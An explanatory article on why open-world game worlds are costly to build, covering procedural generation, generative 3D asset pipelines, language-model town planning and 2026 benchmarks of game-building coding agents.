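# Generative AI for open-world games and its effects on game studios

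## What is an open-world game, and why does its world cost so much to make?

An open-world game is a video game set in one large, continuous space where players choose where to go and in what order to do things. Well-known examples are *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim*, *Red Dead Redemption 2* and the *Grand Theft Auto* series. Most such games have a main story, but a player can ignore it for hours to go hunting or explore the far side of the map. The studio has to build these distant areas even though many players will never visit them. Filling a space like this can occupy hundreds of people for several years, and game companies are now asking how much of that work generative AI could do.

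A game divided into levels is less demanding. The player enters a closed space, such as a castle or a racetrack, completes it, and waits while the game loads the next one. Walls and locked doors keep players near the route the designers planned. An open world usually ends only at an ocean or a mountain range, and players can cross it without loading screens. The game loads the models and sounds for the area ahead as the player approaches and drops the ones behind, a technique called streaming. Some games mix the two designs. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, lists open world as one genre among many in its *Microsoft Activision Final Report* (2023) on Microsoft's planned purchase of the publisher Activision, and acknowledges that sorting games by genre is partly subjective.

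### What a world consists of

An asset is a single piece of game content, such as a 3D model, a texture (the image that covers a model's surface), an animation or a sound. Assets need a game engine, software such as Unity or Unreal that stores the game's state, applies its rules and draws its images. The CMA lists graphics, physics, sound, animation, networking and memory management among an engine's usual functions. When a player drives into a lamp post, the engine detects the collision, works out how the post falls and plays the sound of the crash. If the post should still be lying there ten minutes later, the engine also has to record that it fell and where.

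An open world needs all of the following layers, and they have to fit together.

| Layer | Examples | Who mainly makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Hills, coastline, roads, forests | Environment artists, level designers |
| Buildings | Façades, interiors, staircases | Concept artists, environment artists, level designers |
| Props | Furniture, bins, food, tools | 3D modellers, texture artists |
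| Characters | Bodies, faces, clothes | Concept artists, character artists |
| Animation | Walking, climbing, opening a fridge | Animators, motion-capture performers |
| Sound | Footsteps, traffic, music | Sound designers, composers |
| Dialogue | Story scenes, remarks by passers-by | Writers, voice actors |
| Quests | Missions and the events that start them | Quest designers, writers |
| Rules | Health, money, how the police react | Game designers, programmers |

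Studios use job titles more loosely than the table suggests. Beyond Extent's *ENV SPECIALISATIONS*, a career guide, warns that "environment artist" in a job advertisement is closer to a collective name for all the work an environment needs, and that applicants should read the details to find out which part the studio means.

### One building, from drawing to test

Suppose a game needs a pawnshop on a street corner that the player can enter and rob. A concept artist draws it, and an art director approves the drawing or sends it back. A level designer then builds a blockout, a rough version made of plain grey boxes, and plays through it to check whether the doorway is wide enough for two characters to pass, and whether the player can get behind the counter and escape through the back when the police arrive. Moving a wall takes minutes at this stage, but can take days once the wall has shelves,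 wiring and a mural on it.

An environment artist now replaces the boxes with a proper model. Epic Games, which makes the Unreal engine, describes this job as turning concept art and blockouts into an immersive world within gameplay and technical limits. The shop has to suit the gameplay, and its geometry has to be simple enough for the game to draw at the intended frame rate. The artist usually also makes simpler copies of the building for the engine to show from a distance. Other artists supply the guitars and wristwatches in the window.

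The shop then goes to a technical artist. MetStudios, a British college that teaches the subject, describes this role as bridging art and programming. The shop needs an invisible collision shape so that characters do not walk through its walls, and it must fit in memory with the rest of the street. Then the level designer places the shop in the world, a sound designer adds the door chime, and a programmer or scripter makes the till open and the owner call the police.

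Testers then try to break the shop. They drive a car through the window, rob the shop twice in a row, or leave in the middle of the alarm and come back at night. Each fault goes back to whoever made the faulty part, and the repair can cause new faults. If someone thickens a wall to stop the camera poking through it, the owner may no longer fit down the aisle. Game Developer's *Using iterative level design to ship Skyrim and Fallout* (2016) covers a talk in which Joel Burgess, who led level design on *Skyrim* at Bethesda Game Studios, described this kind of repeated planning, building, testing and polishing. By the end, eight or nine people have worked on a pawnshop that a player may never enter.

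### Why the cost climbs with size, density and interaction

The work needed to build a world is roughly its area, multiplied by the number of things in each square kilometre and the hours each thing takes. A map twice as long and twice as wide has four times the area. Because the factors multiply, a studio that doubles both the area and the density of its world has four times the work.

Reuse keeps costs from rising that fast. Bethesda builds its worlds from modular kits, sets of walls, floors, arches and corners that snap together in many arrangements. Burgess told 80 Level, a trade site for game artists, that he had built everything from scratch until a 2002 magazine article introduced him to the method. According to PCGamesN, Bethesda has a tiny team of full-time kit artists, who talk constantly with the level designers who will reuse each kit. Burgess and Purkeypile, in *'Fallout 4's'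 Modular Level Design*, call kits essential to how a relatively small team makes an enormous world. Bethesda made *Skyrim* this way with fewer than 100 people in under three years, and just eight level designers produced more than 300 locations, according to a magazine report of a 2012 talk by Burgess that the forum user Dhruin reposted. Procedural generation, which uses hand-written algorithms and random numbers to place things, can make extra area even cheaper.

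So size alone doesn't have to make a world ruinously expensive. It is harder to save money on density, because the parts of a dense world are meant to differ. Rockstar Games built *Grand Theft Auto VI*, released on 19 November 2026, with a great deal of this variety. In The Star's *The grand ambitions of 'Grand Theft Auto VI'* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, the art director Aaron Garbut said his team had designed each pedestrian individually, where other developers might have had an algorithm mix body parts and clothes. "Every room in the game, somebody thought about this," he said, down to the marks that glasses leave on a table.

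Rockstar's own figures suggest that a game world's density can grow at a different rate from its size. The map of *Grand Theft Auto VI* is three times as large as the playable area of *Red Dead Redemption 2*, the studio's previous game. The number of animations rose from 55,000 in *Grand Theft Auto V* (2013) to 300,000 in *Red Dead Redemption 2* (2018) and well over 600,000 in the new game. That number depends mostly on what characters can do rather than on the map's area, since the same walk works on any street. The largest proportional increase, more than fivefold, came with a game set in a thinly populated American countryside, so a studio can put a lot of labour into a world without crowding it. No public accounts divide a budget between size and density, but staffing gives some indication. GamesRadar+'s *For GTA 6, Rockstar has more than doubled in size* relays a magazine report that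 Rockstar has a Los Angeles branch working almost solely on pedestrians.

Interaction also raises costs, especially for programming and testing. If a game has *n* systems (weather, police, shops, animals) and any two can affect each other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check. Ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Ten missions that players can take in any order allow about 3.6 million sequences, too many to test. Designers therefore keep missions from interfering with one another, and they leave things out. When the New York Times reporter asked about the tennis minigame from *Grand Theft Auto V*, Rob Nelson, who runs Rockstar's Edinburgh studio with Garbut, said players of the new game could pick up a racket and hit a ball but do no more. He said Rockstar had to choose what it could handle.

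### What studios have spent

The industry calls its most expensive games AAA. The CMA notes that the term has no firm definition but usually means a game on which large studios spend a big budget and several years. Most of the money goes on people. If one developer costs $120,000 a year, including salary, office and software, 300 developers working for five years cost $180 million. At the same rate, the labour for *Skyrim* would have cost less than $36 million.

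Few game budgets are published, and those that are measure different things. Publishers gave the CMA confidential figures during its inquiry, and Cryer's *The total cost of the biggest games now reportedly tops $1 billion* takes them from the regulator's report. Activision disclosed the costs of three *Call of Duty* games in a court case, and heise online's *Development of "Call of Duty* lists them. According to Kotaku, the largest figure covers the game's whole life, so it probably includes updates after release. For open-world games, IBISWorld's *Gaming in the UK* gives a total cost for *Cyberpunk 2077*, and Attack of the Fanboy's *Analysts just revealed how much GTA 6 has cost to develop* gives a lower bound for *Horizon Forbidden West*.

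| Game | Cost | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest games, about 2018 | $50–150 million | Development | Cryer |
| Major AAA game approved about 2023 | $200 million | Development | Cryer |
| Unnamed game from a major publisher | $660 million, plus nearly $550 million | Development, plus marketing | Cryer |
| *Cyberpunk 2077* (open world, 2020) | About £246 million | Development and marketing together | IBISWorld |
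| *Horizon Forbidden West* (open world, 2022) | Over $200 million | Development | Attack of the Fanboy |
| *Call of Duty: Black Ops III* (2015) | $450 million | Total development | heise online |
| *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare* (2019) | $640 million | Total development | heise online |
| *Call of Duty: Black Ops Cold War* (2020) | $700 million | Development over the game's life | Kotaku |

Marketing can nearly double a game's total cost, as it did for the unnamed game, and cheaper world-building would not reduce that spending. The *Call of Duty* games, which are shooters rather than open-world games, show that supplying a mass audience with new content every year can cost several hundred million dollars, just as building a large map can. Costs have been rising across the industry for decades. Andy Gavin, a co-founder of the studio Naughty Dog, recalled budgets of about $100,000 in the 1980s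 and $15 million by the early 2000s, according to GamesHub's *Call of Duty* report.

*Grand Theft Auto VI* is probably the most expensive game yet, but nobody outside the company knows what it cost. Analysts estimate that its development cost between $1 billion and $1.5 billion, and the publisher, Take-Two Interactive, declined to confirm any amount to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The CEO behind Grand Theft Auto VI doesn’t play video games*. In October 2026, Rockstar's head of publishing, Jennifer Kolbe, rejected the idea that the budget had passed $1.5 billion but gave no number, according to GamesRadar+'s *Rockstar still won't reveal the cost of GTA 6 development*.

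The estimate is at least plausible. Rockstar had 4,711 employees in August 2026, almost twice as many as in 2018, according to Begeek's *GTA 6 : le budget de 1,5 milliard de dollars contesté* (2026). At the assumed $120,000 each, they would cost about $565 million a year, though some work on other things, such as the online version of the previous game. Nelson has dated an early version of the project to 2015, before the studio turned its attention to *Red Dead Redemption 2*. Staff numbers also leave out contractors, who do a lot of the work on games this size. Activision reportedly told a research firm that it typically used about 15 outside partners on a $100 million game, according to the CMA's report, cited in GamesRadar+'s *Activision says it develops so much content for Call of Duty*.

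Rockstar's spending is atypical. Stephen Totilo, editor of the newsletter Game File, says in *Grand Theft Auto VI defies entertainment economics* (Fischer, 2026) that the series does not have to follow everyone else's rules. By one estimate, nearly 15 million people had ordered a digital copy of the game before release. Most studios' budgets are closer to $200 million, and a failure at that cost can be serious.

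### Two ways to use generative AI

Generative AI refers to models trained on large amounts of data that produce new text, images, 3D shapes, video or code. Skilled work makes up most of an open-world game's development budget, and these models can do some of that work. They can be applied in two different ways. In asset-based generation, AI makes the assets, layouts and code, and a game engine then runs them as usual. The pawnshop is still a model with walls and a collision shape, and somebody still has to check that the door opens. In frame-by-frame generation, a neural network produces each image of a playable world in response to the player's input. The player sees a pawnshop and can walk towards it, but in the pure form of this method there is no 3D model of the shop and no engine recording what the player did inside.

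## How much of a world could be generated before generative AI?

Programmers have used computers to generate parts of game worlds since the late 1970s, without trained models. Procedural generation can produce more land than any player could cross in a lifetime, at almost no cost per square kilometre, but it has been much less useful for filling that land with places worth visiting.

### From a seed to a landscape

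A procedural world starts with a seed, a number that the game picks or the player types in. The game scrambles the seed and a map position into a new number that looks random but is always the same for that seed and position. An ordinary random-number generator is less convenient because it produces numbers in order, so a program has to generate the first 999,999 to get the millionth. In notes on a developers' conference, Middleditch (2017) reports that the programmer Squirrel Eiserloh made a strong case for using noise functions of this kind instead.

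If every point had its own unrelated height, the ground would be a bed of spikes. The program therefore takes random numbers only at the points of a grid and fills in the space between them gradually. The result, smooth noise, looks like rolling hills of roughly equal size. To make the hills less uniform, the program adds more layers, each with bumps half as wide and half as high as the last:

h(x) = Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ n(2ⁱx), for i = 0, 1, 2, …

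Here h(x) is the height at position x and n is the noise function. Suppose x is in kilometres and the scrambling gives n(1) = 0.2, n(2) = 0.6, n(3) = −0.4 and n(5) = −0.6, with straight lines between neighbouring values. With three layers, the height at 1.25 km is:

| Layer (i) | Where the program reads the noise (2ⁱx) | Noise there | Weight (2⁻ⁱ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
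| 1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.6 | 1/4 | −0.15 |
| Sum | | | | 0.20 |

If one unit stands for 200 metres, the ground here is 40 metres high. At 1.5 km, with n(6) = 0.8, the sum is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, or 80 metres, so a player walking that way goes uphill. Games do the same in two or three dimensions, with curves in place of straight lines. A University of Texas lecture describes the best-known version, Perlin noise, which assigns random slopes to the grid points instead of the random heights used here.

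The sum gives only bare ground, and the programmer has to write rules for what goes on it. For a river, the program can start at a high point and keep stepping to the lowest neighbouring point until it reaches the sea. For plants, it can make two more noise maps, one for temperature and one for rainfall, and put cacti where the land is hot and dry. For a house, it can look for flat ground near a road and place a ready-made building there. It has to place rivers before houses, or a house may end up in the water. Rivers are harder to generate in very large worlds, because the spring may lie in an area the game hasn't generated yet. A game can avoid this problem by drawing rivers from a noise map too, but they may not run downhill.

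### How eight bytes can stand for a universe

A 64-bit seed is a row of 64 zeros and ones, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. It takes up eight bytes, the same as eight letters of plain text. It can be this short because the code contains the rules for building the world, and the seed only selects one of the worlds the code can make.

*Elite*, a space-trading game from 1984, had eight galaxies of 256 planets on a home computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Universe in 2048 planetary systems*. Even if the game itself had taken up no memory, that would have left only 16 bytes per planet. David Braben and Ian Bell, who wrote the game, stored just three numbers between 0 and 65,535. In each step, the program adds the three together, drops the first and puts the sum at the end, wrapping round to zero after 65,535. Four steps produce the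 next planet, according to *How the system seeds are twisted to produce entire galaxies of stars*. The numbers for the first planet, Tibedied, are 23,114, 584 and 46,931. They add up to 70,629, which wraps round to 5,093. After four steps the numbers are 52,608, 39,096 and 31,261, which define the second planet.

The program then uses the binary digits to set each system's characteristics. Under the rules in *The algorithms behind the procedural generation of system data*, three digits of Tibedied's first number make its economy poor and industrial, and three digits of its second number make its government feudal. Braben and Bell also wrote a rule that no feudal or anarchic planet can be rich, and the word lists used to describe the inhabitants of some planets as "Small Yellow Bony Lobsters".

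*Minecraft*, a building and survival game, has a 64-bit seed, so it can generate at most 2⁶⁴ worlds. Each extends 30 million metres from the centre in every direction and covers 3.6 billion square kilometres, seven times the surface of the Earth. *No Man's Sky*, which the small British studio Hello Games released in August 2016, also uses a 64-bit seed for its planets. Sean Murray, the studio's founder, wrote in the blog post *No Man's Sky* (2014) that finding them all at one planet a second would take 585 billion years. The console generates a planet when the player arrives, discards it when the player leaves and rebuilds it exactly on the next visit, according to PlayStation Blog's *41 amazing things you might not know about No Man's Sky* (2015). The terrain came from 1,400 lines of code, according to a New Yorker article quoted in Math for Love's *Math that makes worlds* (2015). Murray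 told the magazine that the program could calculate any point without calculating the ones before or after it.

A studio can also use procedural generation to fit one fixed world onto a disc. Asobo Studio's racing game *Fuel* (2009) has an open world of 14,400 square kilometres, about the size of Connecticut, and its seed never changes, so every player gets the same map. Storing a two-byte height for each square metre would take about 29 gigabytes before compression, more than three times the capacity of an Xbox 360 disc. Guinness World Records recognised the map as the largest playable area in a console game. Reviewers praised the graphics and the design of the world, but complained that the racing was sloppy and the rewards were not worth the effort. The game averaged 66 or 67 out of 100 on the review site Metacritic, depending on the version.

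A seed reproduces exactly the same world only if the code stays the same. When *Minecraft*'s developers change the generator, land a player has already explored keeps its old shape, and the new land beside it may begin with a sheer cliff. The seed also doesn't record what players do, so if someone digs a tunnel, the game has to save it separately.

### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

A vast number of worlds can still be dull. Kate Compton, a researcher who had worked on the planets of the 2008 game *Spore*, explained why in a beginner's essay on building generators, which FlowingData (2016) recommended a few days before *No Man's Sky* came out. She wrote that she could easily generate 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal, with every oat in a different position. Each bowl would be mathematically unique, but "the user will likely just see a lot of oatmeal."

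*Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (2025) describes Compton's distinction between perceptual differentiation, the feeling that a thing is not identical to the last one, and perceptual uniqueness, which requires a thing to have a character of its own. Trees on a distant hillside only need differentiation, while a hut that the player has to recognise an hour later needs uniqueness.

Researchers often test a generator's variety by producing many samples, scoring each on a few properties, such as difficulty, and plotting the scores. If the points bunch together, the generator is repeating itself. A wide spread is weaker evidence, because it shows variety only in the measured properties, and players may care about others.

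Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, used information theory to explain why the problem is so common. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program, together with its input, that can produce it. A thousand zeros are simple by this measure, because a two-line program prints them. For a generator with code of length |G| and N possible outputs, they prove that the complexity K* of its most complex output lies between two limits:

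log₂ N ≤ K* ≤ |G| + log₂ N

The upper limit holds because the generator and its seed together are a program that produces the world. With a 64-bit seed, log₂ N is at most 64. A *Minecraft* world seven times the size of the Earth therefore contains at most eight bytes of information beyond what is in the generator.

A studio that wants more intricate worlds can write more code, but that takes time and knowledge of what the world should be like. Letting the generator combine its existing parts more freely takes less work. Each extra bit of seed can double the number of worlds, but it raises the upper limit on their complexity by only one bit. Ten extra bits can give 1,024 times as many worlds without adding any new ideas. Rabii and Cook argue that developers often end up with oatmeal because they take this easier route. Their theorem does not prove that the worlds will look alike, since it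 leaves out human perception. Random static is highly complex by this measure, yet most people would struggle to tell one screen of it from another.

### What happened when players arrived

*No Man's Sky* attracted enormous attention before its release, much of it for the number of planets. Kotaku called that number "pretty deceptive". Motherboard's reviewer was impressed at first, then came to see the planets as only superficially different: "This planet is red. That planet is blue." The reviewer admitted to oversimplifying, "but not by much". Murray had already told the reviewer in March 2016 that players would start to notice the rules, such as the limit on a creature's number of legs, but he hoped that by then they would care more about playing than about how things looked.

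On the PC game shop Steam, the game's user rating soon fell to the lowest category. Players also complained about missing features and poor performance, so the rating was not a clean test of Compton's argument. In 2021, Murray said the rating had taken two years to climb to "mixed" and three more to reach "mostly positive", according to PCGamesN. Engadget's *No Man's Sky finally has a 'very positive' rating on Steam* reported that 80% of nearly 246,000 reviews were positive by November 2024.

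Hello Games won players back partly by giving them more to do. A 2018 update added full multiplayer. *No Man's Sky gets largest update yet to mark 10th anniversary* (Tate, 2026) describes the free Cosmos update of September 2026 as the largest so far. According to Hello Games' *Cosmos Update*, it lets players run a space station, join an alliance and strip wrecks for parts. The studio also reworked the planets several times, so the ratings can't show how much each kind of change helped. They are consistent with what Compton told Motherboard about *Spore*, whose developers had thought they would succeed if the technology worked, then found that making the results meaningful was a separate problem.

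*Starfield* (2023), from the makers of *Skyrim*, has more than 1,000 planets. Reviewers criticised its barren landscapes and its outposts, which recurred with identical layouts, down to the position of individual items. Unlike Compton's bowls of oatmeal, which differ from one another, the repeated outposts failed even the easier standard of differentiation.

Players soon see repeats when a game draws on a fixed set of designs. If a game picks one of 100 outpost designs at random for each site, a player has a better than even chance of seeing some design twice within 13 visits. Doubling the number of designs to 200 doubles the work but only delays that point to about the 17th visit. In *Skyrim*, by contrast, each location had its own place on a single map.

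### What designers still had to supply

The 1,400 lines of terrain code were a small part of the work on *No Man's Sky*. In a talk covered by Kill Screen's *How No Man's Sky paints 18 quintillion worlds with an algorithmic brush*, art director Grant Duncan described a system of blueprints in which artists supplied the raw material and tags kept the combinations plausible. Creatures on a swamp planet, for instance, get waxy skin and look more amphibious, and heavy creatures walk more slowly than light ones. Duncan considered complete randomness useless. In *Minecraft*, the program likewise places the villages, but their houses and farms come from templates that people designed.

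People also have to check the results. Hello Games sent automated cameras to sample planets and reviewed the clips in batches. This could reveal common faults but could never cover all 18 quintillion worlds. For *Spore*, Compton looked at as many planets as she could and kept a list of the seeds that produced good ones. According to Game Developer, she found this faster than writing a proper algorithm. Rabii and Cook quote a joke by the developer Orteil that procedural generation delivers "twice the content in double the time". Some designers also limit what a generator can do. Rabii and Cook describe *Tea Garden*, an independent game whose designer cut its generated flowers from 12 pixels square to 6 because the simpler ones suited the game's style.

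Procedural generation works best for things that a few rules can describe, such as hills, forests and planets seen from orbit. A pawnshop is harder to generate because, although a program can put one on every twentieth street corner and change the colour of the sign, somebody still has to model the counter, write the owner's lines and decide what sets off the alarm.

A trained model can take over some of this work because it learns from examples what a programmer would otherwise have to write as rules. It can learn, for instance, what makes a pawnshop look run-down from thousands of pictures of shops. A designer can ask in ordinary language for a shop that "has seen better days" without working out which settings would produce one. Language models can also operate procedural tools for the designer.

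In terms of Rabii and Cook's inequality, a trained model is a generator with an enormous |G|. Ten billion parameters, the numbers learned in training, take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, and no programmer has to write them. Rabii and Cook left neural networks for future work because the theory of complexity they used was not designed for such models. If the inequality carries over, it allows a trained model to make far more intricate worlds than a few thousand lines of code could, but players may not find those worlds any less alike.

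## How does generative AI build a world out of assets and code?

In asset-based generation, each object starts as a sentence or a picture. The next steps are to make a 3D shape, clean up its surface, and add textures, a skeleton if the object moves, an invisible collision shape and simpler copies for distant viewing. Current models do the first steps quickly, but people still do much of the rest. Language models can also plan whole towns and, as of 2026, write complete small games.

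### How a model makes a 3D shape

Many 3D generators start from a picture. If the user types a description instead, an image model can draw the object first, and a second model predicts its shape, including the back, which the picture doesn't show. *AssetGen* (Wang, Xiang et al., 2026) describes one such system, built at Meta. The system turns one picture into a textured model in about 30 seconds on Nvidia's H100 chips, or a rougher one in about 14.

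An older method needs no 3D training data. A program starts with a vague blob and keeps adjusting it until an image model gives pictures of it from every side a high score as pictures of, say, a chair. The program has to start again for every new object. *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds*, a survey of 3D generation (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), reports that the results often have noisy surfaces, with light and shadow mixed into the colours.

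The newer systems learn from 3D models directly, mostly by a method called diffusion. AssetGen describes a shape by a function that gives the distance from any point to the nearest surface, negative inside the object and positive outside. For a ball with a radius of one metre, the function is the distance from the centre minus one, and the surface is wherever it equals zero. One network compresses this function into a much shorter list of numbers, the code z₀, and can turn the code back into a shape. In training, the program mixes the code of a real object with random noise ε:

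z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

As t increases, α falls and σ rises, with α² + σ² = 1, until only noise remains. A second network receives the mixture and a picture of the object, and learns to predict

v_t = α_t ε − σ_t z₀

A correct prediction of this combination gives back the original code, because α_t z_t − σ_t v_t = z₀. Suppose one number in the code is 0.5, the noise is −1, α_t is 0.6 and σ_t is 0.8. The mixture is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and the correct v_t is −0.6 − 0.4 = −1. Then 0.6 × (−0.5) − 0.8 × (−1) = 0.5, which is the original number.

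To make a new object, the program begins with pure noise. The network's first prediction is a blurry average of many possible shapes, so the program moves only a little way towards it before running the network again. At each step, the program runs the network twice, once with the picture and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that the shape follows the picture more closely. Meta's team trained a faster version that needs 30 steps instead of 120 and one run per step instead of two, which cuts the number of runs from 240 to 30. Once the steps are finished, a standard algorithm finds the surface and covers it with triangles.

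Good 3D training data is scarce. The largest curated collection of 3D objects holds about ten million, compared with at least a billion images or pieces of text for other kinds of model (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine*). Much of the 3D data is also unusable. Meta's team removed around 30% of its licensed collection because the models were duplicates or had far too few or too many polygons. It discarded roughly 30% at a second stage for faults such as leftover scenery, and some of the objects were upside down.

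### From a shape to a working asset

A shape that looks right in a picture may still be unusable in a game. Wu and colleagues call an asset production-ready only if a game engine can use it without manual repair.

The first problem is the mesh, the net of polygons that forms an object's surface. A newly generated shape usually has far more triangles than a game can handle, arranged without regard to how the object will move. AssetGen merges triangles, removes hidden ones and stores the lost detail in a normal map, an image that makes the engine shade a flat surface as if it had bumps. That is enough for a static object, such as a wristwatch in a shop window. But a knee needs rings of polygons around the joint, or it will crease in the wrong places, and Wu and colleagues note that ordinary simplification can't guarantee these rings. Some newer models, trained on artists' meshes, predict a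 mesh piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. Their output typically still lacks materials and a skeleton.

Before adding textures, a program has to cut an object's surface open and lay it flat, like a cardboard box, in a step called UV unwrapping. If a pawnshop's wall and roof overlap in the flat layout, a stain on the wall will also appear on the roof. AssetGen textures an object by generating pictures of it from several sides, projecting them onto the surface and filling in the places that no picture covers.

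An asset's colour texture should not include any lighting, because a shadow painted under a windowsill would still be there at midnight. Engines therefore use separate images for colour, roughness and metal, known as physically based materials, and calculate the lighting themselves. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) describes Tencent's Hunyuan3D, which makes the shape first, then paints it, and includes such materials in its later versions. Commercial services such as Rodin, Tripo and Meshy also export textured assets in common file formats. AssetGen's standard output has a colour texture and a normal map, but no separate images for roughness or metal.

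A character also needs a skeleton and a set of weights that determine how far each bone pulls each point on the skin. With two bones, a point p moves to

p′ = w₁T₁(p) + w₂T₂(p)

where T₁ and T₂ are the bones' movements and the weights add up to one. Suppose a point on a sleeve is 5 cm from the middle of the arm, with weights of one half each, and the wrist twists by 180 degrees while the elbow stays still. One bone leaves the point at +5 cm and the other takes it to −5 cm. The average is zero, so the sleeve pinches shut like a sweet wrapper. Animators avoid this with extra bones and careful weights. Neural networks can now predict skeletons and weights even for monsters, but Wu and colleagues report that methods which copy the weights of a standard human body tend to fail on long skirts and coats.

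Collision shapes are hard to automate. An engine can wrap an object in a simple convex shell, but a shell around the pawnshop would seal its doorway, so somebody has to build the collision shape from several pieces and test it. The shop also needs simpler copies to display at a distance. If all 500 buildings in a town had 10,000 triangles each, the engine would have to draw five million triangles. If it drew 20 nearby buildings at full detail, 80 at 1,000 triangles each and 400 at 100 each, it would draw 320,000.

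An imported object's scale and orientation have to match the rest of the game, and any moving part has to be separate. If a generator produces the pawnshop as a single piece, its door can't open. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) describes CubePart, a system that avoids this by making a separate mesh for each part the user lists. Developers can then attach animations and scripts to these meshes, for example to the parts of a vehicle.

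### Which steps fail most often

No published test gives a failure rate for each of these steps. In their survey, Wu and colleagues found that researchers almost never measure the quality of a mesh's structure, and that even systems built to work with an engine lacked systematic figures on whether their output was usable. Most tests score appearance, which makes generated assets seem closer to finished than they are. Wu and colleagues would like studies to have technical artists judge the assets and estimate the cleanup time, which hardly any have done.

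The work that people still do by hand is the best available guide to what is hardest to automate. The survey found no automated system that handled collision meshes, full sets of detail levels and physical properties such as weight and friction. Rigging and mesh structure are the next hardest, mainly for characters, and static props are the easiest. This ranking is based on a judgement about tools rather than a count of failures, and it could soon be out of date because coding agents can now operate modelling software.

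Generators do much better when they start from parts people have already checked. In a 2025 experiment described by Luo and colleagues, the researchers reviewed a library of rooms and game mechanics that a language model had helped build. A program then arranged the pieces into levels and repaired faults. Of 6,000 attempts, 95.47% produced levels that ran in a Unity simulation without further problems. The figure applies to a reviewed library in one survival-horror setting, so it can't be used to predict how a language model would do alone.

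### Planning a town in words

A language model can describe a plausible town, but it is much less reliable at placing objects precisely. If it writes coordinates for hundreds of buildings, some will overlap or block the road. Most systems therefore use the model to write a plan and leave the geometry to other programs.

A designer might ask for a fishing town with a poor quarter behind the harbour. The AI model turns the request into a structured list of districts, building types and relationships, such as "pawnshop, within 100 metres of the station". A procedural tool draws the streets and divides the land into plots. Another program searches a library for suitable buildings, and a solver places them so that doors face the street and nothing overlaps. If the layout breaks a rule, the model receives an error report and revises the plan.

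Wu and colleagues place two research systems, CityCraft and WorldCraft, in this tradition. CityCraft extends language-guided planning to whole cities. WorldCraft divides the work among several language-model agents, which customise objects, optimise the layout and control how a camera moves through the scene. In both, language specifies the intention, and hand-written procedures produce most of the large-scale structure. UnrealLLM, a related system, translates a request into instructions for Unreal's existing procedural tools.

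A plan in this form is easy to change because the team can read it, compare it with yesterday's version and move the pawnshop by editing one line. But the model can only use operations that somebody has built into the tools. Editing the world directly gives it more freedom, but Luo and colleagues note that consistency becomes harder to maintain. Wu and colleagues found that neither noise functions nor image models reliably capture real geography, where roads follow valleys and landmarks sit where people could see or reach them.

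### Scenes that arrive whole

Other systems generate an entire place without working from a list of objects. World Labs' Marble and Tencent's HY-World 2.0 produce 3D scenes that users can explore and export to other software. A common format for such scenes is the Gaussian splat, a cloud of soft, coloured blobs that together look like a solid scene. LayerPano3D, a research system, separates a panoramic picture into layers by depth and turns them into a splat scene that a viewer can move through.

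An exported scene is a fixed file, so a street is still there when the player turns round, whereas a network that generates the game frame by frame has to draw the street again. But a splat scene is a cloud of blobs, with no surface to stand on and no marked boundary between a chair and the floor. A studio can use it as distant scenery or as a sketch, but a playable area needs meshes, preferably one for each object. Luo and colleagues report that a system named WorldSculpt reconstructs separate meshes from splat scenes, including generated ones. Their test measured how accurately it rebuilt the objects, so a studio would still have to add collision, routes and objectives and try them out in a game.

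### Agents that write, run and repair a game

The pawnshop also needs code. A coding agent is a language model that can read and change files, run programs, examine the results and try again. To make the till open, it might write a script that fails to compile because of a misspelled name. It corrects the name, starts the game and takes a screenshot, but the till is still shut. The screenshot can't show whether the button failed or the agent never pressed it, so the agent also needs a record of its inputs and of what the engine did.

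Some systems give this job to a second agent. In Play2Code, one agent writes a browser game while another plays it and sends back a list of repairs. Phaser (2026), which makes a framework for browser games, limits errors differently. Its agent assembles ready-made components and draws simple art in code, and the game must pass its acceptance tests before it can go online.

Luo and colleagues collect results from several 2026 tests of such agents:

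| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GameDevBench | 333 game-development tasks | GPT-5.4 passed 41.1%, or 52.0% when it could see screenshots and video |
| UnityBench-Mini3D | 77 Unity projects | Best score 72.5%; the average fell from 80.9% on easy tasks to 35.2% on hard ones |
| GameEngineBench | 110 changes to existing Unreal projects | Best agent solved 55.5%; 31 tasks defeated every agent |
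| OpenGameEval | 84 tasks in Roblox's editor | Best model passed 51.7% on the first attempt |
| CEGame-Bench | Complete games in five engines | Games reached their ending in 16% of runs |

The last result, from CEGame-Bench, is the most relevant to building a whole game. Its agents earned most of the points for putting a project together but usually less than half of the points for how the game played. Engineers working with coding agents built reference games that scored close to the maximum, so the tasks were achievable with a skilled person involved. The benchmark appeared in October 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and the gameplay scores may already be too low for the newest models.

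Larger projects are harder for models. In another test, JAMER, models had to rewrite missing functions in existing projects. A project passed if it ran for 30 seconds with nobody playing, which is a low standard. On average, 80.4% of the small projects passed, but only 5.7% of the large ones did. An open-world game would be larger than any project in these tests, although a developer would normally give an agent one part of it at a time and let it try repeatedly.

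Working code doesn't guarantee an appealing game either. In 3D GameDev Arena, two agents had almost the same score for function, 59.8 and 59.4. When people compared the games without knowing which agent had made them, one agent's rating was 69 and the other's was 26.

### What agents built in 2026

The best-known demonstration is *Saltline*, a shooter set in a rainy container port. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 a single prompt and no further feedback. Fikar reports in *Claude napsal 3D střílečku v 1,4 MB HTML souboru* that the model worked for about eight hours, cost roughly $550, and produced one 1.4-megabyte web page. The page has no separate texture or sound files because its code generates everything. The player has to cut three communication relays while drones and robot dogs chase them. The game is complete, but it takes place in one location.

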